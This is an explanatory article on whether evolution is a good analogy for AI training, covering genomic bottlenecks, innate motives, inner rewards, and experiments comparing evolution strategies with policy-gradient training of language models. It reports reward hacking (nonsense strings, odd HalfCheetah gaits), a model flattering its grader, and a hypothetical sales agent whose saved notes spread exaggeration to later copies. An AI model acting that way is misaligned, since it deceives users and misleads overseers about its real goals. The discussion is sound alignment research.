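The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify every one, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's brain has too many connections for that, so its genome has to encode rules for growing them. A rule can be much shorter than the wiring it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size.

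Rules can still produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and layout, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way. He notes that our genome could have been larger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. He suspects that the small size helps by favouring rules that generalize.

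What a trained network learns does not have to pass through a genome. When developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task, they usually copy all or most of its connections, so what it learned carries over.

### An artificial genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ability can survive such compression. The study used one network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. The genome network takes the binary labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running this network on every pair of neurons builds the task network.

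In each round of training, the task network practised briefly, then the genome network learned to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could and generated a new task network for the next round. Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 rounds for handwritten digit recognition.

The digit network had 636,010 parameters and its genome had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. A newly generated network recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, new networks still recognised 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, new networks scored 76% with 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, new networks played almost as well as trained ones even with about 3,500-fold compression.

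The compressed networks started further ahead on CIFAR-10 but did not learn faster. A genome that had evolved for recognising digits gave no head start in recognising pictures of clothing, and slowed learning slightly.

One result that bears on goals comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running fast. Networks trained without a genome often found odd ways to move it forward, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Networks trained with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by half, the compressed networks also adapted faster, because the others first had to unlearn their odd movements. The bottleneck seems to have filtered out ways of earning reward that the designers did not intend. But this was one task with four training runs per condition, and 4.9-fold compression is very mild compared with a factor of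 600,000.

The experiment also differs from evolution in how it finds the genome. It used gradient descent at both levels, and each round wrote what the task network had learned back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. The experiment therefore shows how much a small genome can hold, but not whether natural selection would find such a genome.

Everything the artificial genome had to connect was also in a known place. Each input neuron's label gave its position in the image, and each output neuron stood for one digit from the start. Concepts that a brain learns during its life have no such fixed labels.

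### Concepts without an address

Developers who want an AI to value trees can expect it to form a concept of a tree during training, but they cannot tell beforehand which neurons will encode the concept, or how. They therefore cannot write code in advance that detects when the AI is thinking of trees and rewards it. Alex Turner, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), argues that the genome is in the same position. A child forms the concept of death over several years, and no gene can specify in advance a connection from wherever the brain encodes that concept to the circuits for fear. By the same argument, the genome cannot detect that someone is thinking about status, family or cheating on a partner.

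The genome can use signals that arrive in a fixed place. Retinal cells are in predictable locations, so genes could specify a simple detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina and triggers reward.

The genome might be able to locate a learned concept if the concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that in people blind from birth, brain areas take on dramatically different functions. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they care about other people. He put the probability that evolution had found some other workaround below 4%, raised his estimate to about 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

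Genetic fitness is an especially hard target. It has no smell, taste or shape, and it becomes clear only decades after the actions that affected it, so it makes a poor teaching signal for a brain. No human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. The genome's inability to locate this concept in the brain can explain why people lack a desire to spread their genes. A shortage of bits could not, because extra bits do not help a genome locate a concept that no brain has yet formed.

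### From a taste receptor to ice cream

The genome specifies a receptor on the tongue that responds to sugar, a nerve path from it to the brain, and a circuit that turns the signal into reward. Each has a predictable place in the body. Selection favoured them because sweet foods such as ripe fruit supplied energy in ancestral environments.

A child then tastes ice cream for the first time. The sugar triggers the receptor, the receptor triggers the reward, and the brain raises the value of whatever came just before, such as the sight of the cone. A simple textbook rule for this kind of learning is

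V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is how much reward the child expects from ice cream, r is the reward it delivers, and α is a learning rate. If r is 1 and α is 0.3, V rises from 0 to 0.3 after the first helping, 0.51 after the second and 0.66 after the third. After ten helpings it is 0.97.

The child soon acts on the learned value before tasting anything. She hears the jingle of an ice cream van and asks for money. As an adult, she walks three streets out of her way to a particular shop. The genome contains nothing about jingles, shops or ice cream. The reward depends on sweetness, not on calories or offspring, so a sweetener without calories can also trigger it.

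Quintin Pope, a critic of the evolution analogy, gives a similar account in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). A reader replied that Yudkowsky would tell basically the same story. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about what it implies. Yudkowsky sees a system that was selected for one thing and ended up wanting another, while Pope sees a person who was rewarded for eating ice cream and learned to like it, as one would expect from a reward. An AI developer can also see exactly which actions earn reward in training, which nobody can do with a brain.

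### How specific innate motives can be

Newly hatched chicks follow their mother, although the genome does not encode what she looks like. A crude innate detector responds to large things that move nearby. In a normal nest that is the mother, so the chick's brain learns her appearance in detail and attaches the urge to follow to what it has learned. A comment on Turner's essay calls this method "proxy matching" and holds that it is evolution's general solution to the address problem. The comment extends the idea to sexual attraction and jealousy, where innate circuits could pick up the smiles, glances and laughter that pass between a partner and a rival. The method should fail when early surroundings are abnormal, and chicks can indeed imprint on a human or a glider.

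Turner answers that imprinting relies on direct sensory signals, which he had always allowed. He asks what crude signal could reliably single out something as abstract as being cheated.

Another commenter argues that animals sought food and avoided danger long before they had large learning brains, so their bodies already had working circuits for hunger and fear. On this account, the newer parts of the brain learned to predict the signals from these circuits, which connected learned concepts to them. The thought of a stranger with a weapon can therefore trigger the older fear response, though no gene specifies where the concept of a weapon will form. Turner agrees that his essay should have discussed this, but he doubts there is evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

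Much of this dispute is about whether to call a concept "accessible" if the genome reaches it only through a learned link. For goals, the important question is how reliably that link forms. It seems to form reliably for things that ancestors could see, smell or feel in their bodies, such as a parent, a mate or a predator. Innate responses to such things can be quite specific. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of hatchling turtles heading for the sea and humans recognising face-like shapes before birth.

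Babies also belong on that list, since they have faces, cries and a smell. Selection could have used these signals to build a much stronger craving for babies than most people have. So the address problem explains why people do not value genetic fitness as such, but not why couples who could raise ten children often stop at two.

The psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role than Turner does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mentions them in an answer to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Byrnes thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the psychologists' view, which would explain some of their disagreements with him.

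*The heritability of human values* criticises views like Turner's using behaviour genetics, which attributes part of the difference between people's values to their genes. Heritability alone does not settle the question, because genes can affect values without encoding them. For example, a variant that strengthens the fear response might make its carriers more cautious about money and politics. A commenter on the essay guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

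### Why the best inner reward was not fitness

A genome that could reward fitness directly might still do better by rewarding something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set up the problem as a search for the best reward function r\*:

r\* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the life of an agent that learns from a given reward function in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E is the average over many such lives. There are two processes, one inside the other. The agent learns to earn reward, and an outer search picks the reward function whose learners end up fittest.

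In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agents rarely ate.

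The difference was much larger in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could not see a worm until it reached one, and after each meal the next worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned its moves as if its present surroundings told it everything relevant, so it expected food where it had found food before. These are the average numbers of worms it ate in a life of 10,000 steps:

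| Reward function | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only (the same as fitness) | 1.1 |
| No reward, so that the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found: a little for eating, much more for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

When eating was its only reward, the agent soon got stuck waiting in an empty corridor. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, and the agent with this reward explored and ate over 370 times as much. Selecting only for worms eaten would therefore have favoured an agent rewarded mainly for novelty.

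Another experiment in the same paper produced something like childhood play. Food came in closed boxes, but in one version all the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still made opening boxes mildly attractive, so the agents learned early where the boxes were and how to open them, and could eat the food as soon as it appeared.

Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the learner's limits. An agent would do well with a plain reward for fitness if it lived long enough in stable surroundings and its learning method eventually found the best behaviour. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by aiming to maximize its number of descendants. Selection for proxies should then be strongest where the learner understands least. A language model that starts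 RL after pretraining is better placed than the worm-eater, because it can already solve some of its training problems and so can learn from a plain pass-or-fail reward.

The worlds were tiny, and the experimenters searched through the reward functions directly instead of simulating evolution. The results show that selection can favour inner rewards that differ from fitness, but not that it would find the best ones.

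### A billion updates and then deletion

The reward experiments are a case of two-level optimization, in which an outer process selects a learning procedure that then runs inside each individual. Several critics of the evolution analogy hold that human evolution had this structure and that AI training mostly lacks it.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, learning within a lifetime to the training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained network. In this comparison, the only counterpart to natural selection is the engineers, who design the code on purpose.

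Byrnes expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms themselves rather than leave the job to automated search. Automated search is good at producing things that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, but a single test can take weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes does not infer that AI will be safe, and he expects hard problems with inner goals whether engineers or automated search design the algorithms.

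In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope compares the speeds of learning within a lifetime and natural selection. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general while its alignment fails. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one step. What a person learns is lost at death, except for what passes into culture. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

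The second figure assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody has measured the information in a brain update, so 100,000 is only a rough figure. The contrast with AI training is clearer, because a large pretraining run makes on the order of a million updates to the same network, which the developer keeps.

According to Pope, an AI developer who wanted to repeat the human case would have to build an inner learner whose loss function leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. Even a developer who cared only about capabilities would avoid it, because it wastes so much computation.

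The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds these conditions too strict. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone creates the inner learner deliberately, and that the inner learner only needs to be better at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. Pope replied that his list describes how to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, and does not cover every way an AI could go wrong.

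Defenders of the analogy can also apply it to the AI industry as a whole, with training code as the genome. AI companies try out many versions of their code, keep what works, and start most new models from random parameters. Pope objects that programmers choose a training method for very different reasons from those that led evolution to the brain. Programmers can also partly foresee what a reward will teach and change the reward before the next run.

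### Modern humans as a new training run

Pope argues that human evolution is no evidence about how a trained network will behave when its inputs change. The usual argument treats the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment, meaning use after training has ended. Pope objects that a person born today starts with an untrained brain and learns her values from modern experience, which includes ice cream. On his account, evolution trained one system in the ancestral environment and a fresh copy in the modern one, and the two turned out differently.

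Mowshowitz replies in his *Response* that this is little comfort. If a system's values depend so heavily on the data and conditions of its training, then developers, who change both with every new model, should expect the values to change too. Pope finds it obvious that a system's values come from its training, and thinks this gives developers the means to influence them.

Pope is right about brains. A closer human parallel to deployment would be an adult forager who moves to a modern city. Even he would keep learning, and he would probably like ice cream within a day. But the genome did not start afresh. Selection shaped the sugar receptor and its reward circuit in old surroundings, and they now operate largely unchanged in new ones. At the level of the genome, training and use do differ, and a reward function failed to generalize.

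AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose a company trains an automatic grader on short answers and then uses it to reward long research reports. If the grader scores confident wording highly because it was correlated with correctness in the short answers, the new model will learn to sound confident. The human case is better evidence about reusing a reward in this way than about a network that receives new inputs after training has ended.

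A mismatch between score and goal can also arise without two levels of optimization. The CoinRun agent acquired one through ordinary RL on its own parameters, with no genome in between. The two-level structure may still make such mismatches larger or more common.

### Fast learners inside trained networks

The contrast between the two processes was sharper in 2021 than it is now. Byrnes thought general intelligence would need a kind of learning in which an AI works on a question for ten minutes and what it learns in the first five is essential to what it does in the next five. He wrote that GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, did not work like this.

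Language models can learn within a single text, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user invents a code and shows a model three coded words, the model can often code a fourth. Its parameters do not change, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Reasoning models extend this by writing long chains of thought before they answer, in which later steps can depend on much earlier results. Some assistants also save notes that they can read in later conversations.

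Charlie Steiner, answering CuriousApe11, suggested in 2023 that evolution may be the better analogy for future systems that learn how to learn. Others have since asked whether long reasoning brings back Pope's conditions. The lengths of such chains allow a rough comparison with his 1.2 billion brain updates, if one token counts as one step of inner learning:

- At about 23,000 tokens per competition problem, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 takes some 50,000 times fewer steps than Pope's human generation.
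- An agent that writes a million tokens on a programming task is still short by a factor of 1,200.
- An agent that wrote 40 tokens per second without a break, and kept useful notes, would reach 1.2 billion in about a year.

A token probably contributes less learning than a brain update, because it adds to the text the model reads without changing the model's connections. It is also unclear how much stronger this in-context learning is than training. Critics of the comparison point out that training a model on a handful of examples can work better than putting them in its context.

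In the experiment in which RL trained only 13 parameters, the outer process supplied 26 bytes, and the rest of the model's skill at mathematics came from pretraining and from its reasoning within each attempt. In that respect, RL on a reasoning model resembles a small genome paired with a capable learner.

A reasoning model starts each problem with everything it absorbed in pretraining, including a great deal about what people value, whereas a newborn starts with none of its parents' knowledge. Training can also act on the reasoning itself, because a policy gradient adjusts the probability of every token in the chain of thought. Natural selection could not act on human reasoning this way, because genes could not record what a person thought on the way to a decision.

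This advantage holds only while training continues. Once an agent is deployed, its parameters usually stay fixed and it learns through the notes it keeps. If a sales agent writes down that customers buy more when it exaggerates, later sessions may act on the note even though no training run rewarded exaggeration. Other copies could also read the note, which would then spread as human culture does, without another round of training. The developer can read the notes, delete them or train on them, as often as it is willing to pay for the checking.

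## Whether networks trained by evolution and by gradients learn different things

Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning (RL) usually bring the same language model to similar scores on the same task, although evolution strategies change the parameters far more. In small image classifiers, the architecture seems to determine much of what a network learns. The optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters) generally matters less as the training data grow. Experiments that train the same network with different optimizers separate the effect of credit assignment from that of genomes and lifetimes, and so far they cover accuracy, forgetting and simplicity. None of these studies compares learned goals directly, though one experiment on reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not want) comes close.

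### Thirty mutants of a language model

Earlier work on evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters at most. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues trained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using only 30 mutants per step. Each mutant is a copy of the current network, the parent, with a small random number added to every parameter. The update is

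θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the list of random numbers for mutant i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations its score lies above the population's average, N is the number of mutants and α is the step size. The parent therefore moves towards the better mutants and away from the worse ones. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* makes mutants cheaper by multiplying two thin random matrices. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, this can take as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

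Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two policy-gradient methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead compares each answer with a baseline from a second network. The task was Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to make a target number from given numbers, such as 10 from 2, 3 and 4.

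With the same number of problem evaluations, evolution strategies improved on the original models by an average of 36.4%, compared with about 21% for GRPO and 17.9% for PPO. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reached 14.4% with evolution strategies and 0.3% with either RL method. Qiu and colleagues suggest that RL had too few successes to learn from, while changing the parameters directly could produce a better model to start from.

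Later comparisons did not reproduce such a large advantage. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less, but by 22 points for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and found that evolution strategies were more accurate on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Abdi and colleagues point out that GRPO implementations, training settings and scoring differ between studies. On this evidence, neither method is consistently more accurate.

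Evolution strategies are also only loosely similar to natural selection. When Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles, the parent kept improving through long stretches in which all 30 mutants did worse than it did. Large random changes damage the network by a similar amount in every direction, so the differences between damaged mutants still indicate which directions help. The algorithm then moves the parent a much smaller distance along the weighted average of the mutants' changes, which avoids the damage. The model improved less when the experimenters moved the parent only toward the best mutant, by a step of normal size. Natural selection cannot average changes this way, with negative weights for the worse mutants.

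### A reward that nonsense can earn

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on how much the length of the model's answer differed from that of the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn the full reward.

When training included little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking.

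The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the methods explore differently. GRPO samples each token at random, so it will occasionally produce a nonsense symbol, and the high reward then makes that symbol more likely. Evolution strategies instead change the parameters and score each mutant's behaviour as a whole. The second explanation is that evolution strategies raise the average score of a neighbourhood of similar networks, so a hack that works only at one precise setting of the parameters adds little to that average.

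Both explanations are still hypotheses, and the experiment covered one task and one model, with four runs per setting. Under the second explanation, averaging over nearby parameters would protect only against hacks that small parameter changes break. If a habit of flattering the grader survived those changes as well as a habit of helping users, averaging would not remove it. The experiment also did not test what either trained model would pursue in a new situation, since both were scored on the kind of question they had trained on.

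### Random walks through parameter space

The clearest difference between the two methods is how far they move the parameters. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. Evolution strategies had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO after the first task and 107 times as far after the second.

Nearly all of this movement was random. If a direction in parameter space has no effect on the score, the mutants' scores say nothing about it, but the update still adds some random movement along it. For a network in which almost every direction is like this, the expected squared distance after T steps is

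α²dT/N,

where d is the number of parameters. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 mutants, that is 7,500, so the distance should be about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula gives 173, and so did the measurement.

Larger populations drift less, as in genetics. Hoy and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar random walks in the evolution of influenza. The same drift should affect the balance between two goals that always score equally, as in the CoinRun example, though nobody in these studies tested this.

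The wandering did little harm to performance on the trained tasks. Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions, and the mixtures were about as accurate as the originals. Although the two methods had moved the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, the mixtures revealed no region of low accuracy between the two models.

### Disagreement about forgetting

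Random movement could still damage skills that the training score does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under evolution strategies, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that large movements need not cause forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics problems and a fourth on harder ones, with 32 mutants per step. On five tests outside the training task, the first three models' average single-try scores changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. They could also reset most of the changed parameters to their original values with little loss on the trained task, so a small share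 of the changes produced most of the improvement.

| Study | Training | Parameter movement compared with GRPO | Untrained skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | 200 Countdown problems | About 1,000 times as far | HellaSwag fell by about 10% from its best score; stable under GRPO |
| Hoy and colleagues | Four tasks in turn, 200 problems each | 87 to 107 times as far | General knowledge fell 3.7 points and rose 0.8 under GRPO; instruction-following rose 2.2 and fell 1.3 under GRPO |
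| Ba and colleagues | Larger sets of mathematics problems | 41 to 44 times as far | Mostly kept |

Ba and colleagues suspect that the model in the first study overfitted its small training set. That may be right, and it could also apply to Hoy and colleagues, who also used 200 problems per task. But their second model, Llama-3.2-3B, forgot a great deal under evolution strategies. Its Countdown score fell from 37.4% after it learned the task to 20.3% after three more tasks, while under GRPO the score rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. This was a single run, but it suggests that forgetting is a real risk when evolution strategies are used with small training sets and many steps, even if it can be avoided.

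### One good answer or many different ones

The two methods also leave models with different habits. GRPO tends to make a model's answers more alike, while evolution strategies keep more of their variety. Ba and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often a model solved a problem on one try and how often at least one of 32 tries succeeded. On four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, these were the averages:

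| | One try | At least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| After GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| After evolution strategies | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO did better when the model gave a single answer, and evolution strategies did slightly better at finding a solution among many answers. Ba and colleagues report that a separate comparison, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), found a similar pattern.

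Some of the larger gaps between evolution strategies and GRPO in these results probably have little to do with reasoning. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the original Llama-3.2-3B was right 23% of the time on one try, which is no better than guessing. It answered 90.4% of questions correctly at least once in 32 tries. Evolution strategies raised that figure to 95.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 88.4%. A model that varies its guesses will almost always hit the right one of four options within 32 tries, so this result mainly reflects how much the model's answers vary.

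The two methods also made their largest parameter changes in different parts of the network. With evolution strategies, these changes were mostly in the layers that rescale signals or route information between tokens. With GRPO, in the two models examined, they were where tokens enter the network or where it produces its output. Two models with similar scores may therefore have changed in different ways internally.

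### How far random guessing gets

Both methods start from a network that gradient descent has already pretrained, and this shared starting point may matter more than the choice between them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested an even cruder method, with only one round of mutation. It generated up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best on the training problems, and combined their answers by vote. For models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies given the same training compute.

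The comparison favoured the guessing method, because it took a vote among the answers of 50 guessed versions, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered only once. Some of the gain also came from better formatting of answers. But the success rate of guessing rose with model size, and guessing has almost no chance of working without pretraining. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained networks have many useful specialists nearby in parameter space, so almost any search method will find some.

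Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but reject this explanation. They left the model's parameters unchanged and added a fixed random bias to its scores for possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the parameters. The gains can therefore come from producing varied answers, selecting the better sources of answers, and voting.

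*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that guessing works less well when tested on fresh problems. The experimenters tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the 20 per model that scored best on school mathematics problems. In 12 of the models, at least some of the 20 still helped on new problems, but on average only a fifth of them did, so most of the selected changes had scored well by luck.

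### Which solutions come up most often

Researchers have also studied the same question in small networks trained from scratch, which avoids the complication of pretraining. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would fail on new data. Gradient descent usually finds one that works on new data, and researchers disagree about whether this is due to the optimizer or the architecture.

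Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting points until each classified its training examples perfectly. They then counted how often the copies produced each labelling of a whole test set. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often the same labelling would occur if they drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely across several architectures, datasets and variants of gradient descent. Some labellings were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and the most probable were simple and mostly correct.

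Mingard and colleagues had to estimate the second set of frequencies with a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Chiang and colleagues (2023) instead drew random parameters until a network fitted all the training examples. They found that, in small settings, such networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein repeated this kind of experiment more carefully in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), using two classes of images and at most 32 training examples. Networks trained by gradient descent did better than networks found by guessing. Making the networks wider helped gradient descent but made little difference to guessing, so the benefit of width depended on the optimizer. Making them deeper worsened the results of both methods, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

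The size of the training set may explain the conflict. Random sampling takes far too long with hundreds of examples, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate the results. Across training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the set grew. The networks had at most about 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, so they were very different from language models.

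Theory also shows that architecture alone does not always make a network generalize. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, guessing weights at random fails to generalize when the network is wide relative to its depth. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) suggests that some optimizers partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple solutions. Adam, for example, often generalizes worse than plain gradient descent, possibly because its rescaled steps weaken this bias.

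### Why evolution also favours simple forms

Simple solutions can be common because they leave more parameters, or more of the genome, free to vary. Suppose a genome has 100 letters with two possible values each. A symmetrical shape can reuse the same instructions for several parts, so perhaps only 20 letters have to take particular values. The other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ genomes produce the shape. If an irregular shape needs 60 particular letters, only 2⁴⁰ genomes produce it. Among random genomes, the symmetrical shape is about a trillion times more common than the irregular one.

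Mutation therefore produces the symmetrical shape far sooner. If that shape is useful, it may spread through the whole population before the irregular one appears, and selection cannot favour a shape that no organism has. Iain Johnston and colleagues (2022) found that biological evolution tends to produce simple, symmetrical forms, for example in clusters of proteins, because many genotypes produce them. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, co-wrote both this study and the one by Mingard and colleagues.

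Gradient descent starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, rather than trying out networks at random. A solution that many parameter settings produce can usually be reached from more starting points, so training ends there more often.

The same argument could apply to goals. If more parameter settings produce a simple proxy than the intended goal, and the two score equally well in training, evolution and gradient descent should both tend to find the proxy. But what counts as simple depends on the system. A taste for sugar is much easier for a genome to specify than a desire to spread one's genes, whereas a language model pretrained on human text already has concepts of both. The two processes may therefore produce different goals even if they share a bias towards simplicity.

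### Flat minima

Both processes are also thought to favour flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, because noise pushes a network out of a narrow minimum more easily than out of a wide one. Many researchers have believed that flat minima generalize better, which would be another advantage that evolution and gradient descent share.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic question this in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. They trained networks to recognise eight of the ten handwritten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks in flatter minima coped better with corrupted images, but they were no better at the new digits and learned them no faster. Kucharavy and his colleagues think flatness reflects redundancy. A network that recognises a digit by several separate features can lose one of them and still recognise it, much as some organisms tolerate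 mutations because they have backups.

If they are right, a flat minimum makes whatever the network has learned more robust, including a mistaken goal. But the experiment does not show whether evolution finds flatter minima than gradient descent, because the researchers varied the network's width, the size of the training batches and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In a separate test, they trained a network of about 10,000 parameters by mutation, with 20 mutants per step and settings copied from gradient descent. It passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, which shows that the method works, but that accuracy is too low to conclude much about the final solution.

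Researchers could compare goals directly by borrowing the method of Mingard and colleagues. They would train thousands of identical small agents, half by mutation and half by gradient descent, on a task in which two goals always earn the same score. They would then place the agents in situations where the goals conflict and count how many in each half pursued each goal. If the proportions matched, the architecture and the task would be the main influences on which goal an agent learns. If they differed, credit assignment would affect which goal an agent learns as well as how fast it learns.

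## What selection pressure settles about a goal and what it leaves open

As the CoinRun example showed, selection cannot separate two goals that produce the same behaviour in every training situation, however many samples it uses. Which goal a system ends up with then depends on its starting point and on what its learning process picks up most easily. If two goals produce different behaviour in only one situation out of 10,000, that difference is close to the smallest that either human evolution or a large RL run can select on.

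A learned goal can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can match a correct score in training and depart from it later, which is misgeneralization, or it can faithfully follow a wrong score, as with the model that learns to flatter its grader. More selection pressure in the right situations corrects a misgeneralized goal, but it makes a system follow a wrong score more closely.

### What happens to goals with equal scores

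Suppose that a model succeeds in 6% of its attempts at a task because it wants to help the user, succeeds in 4% because it wants to please the grader, and fails in the other 90%. Both motives earn the same reward, but that does not guarantee that training will keep their ratio at 60 to 40.

The replicator equation, the standard description of selection in a large population, says that each variant's share x changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the variant's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The shares of equally fit variants change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In a small population, genetic drift changes this ratio at random.

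A policy gradient can behave differently. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a toy model in which each strategy i has its own parameter θᵢ and a probability πᵢ proportional to e^θᵢ. The average update to θᵢ is proportional to

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Because of the factor πᵢ, the more common strategy gets larger updates even though its reward is no higher. In the example, the wish to help would account for 69% of successes by the time the model succeeds half the time, and for 92% by the time it succeeds in 99% of attempts. If the wish to please the grader had started with the larger share, it would have won by the same margin.

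Early luck matters too. In simulated runs that started from an exact tie, the winner depended on which strategy turned up in the first few samples. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the runs more alike, much as a larger population reduces genetic drift.

Geodesic also simulated motives that lead to the same actions in training and different ones afterwards. Runs that started with different mixtures of these motives had indistinguishable success rates throughout training. In a new situation after training, only the run that had started with more of the aligned motive did well.

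The growing imbalance depends on giving each strategy its own parameter. In the earlier example of an agent that steers by a weighted sum of two directions, the difference between the weights did not change. The score does not pull the system towards the goal its designers intended in either case.

### The coin at the end of the level

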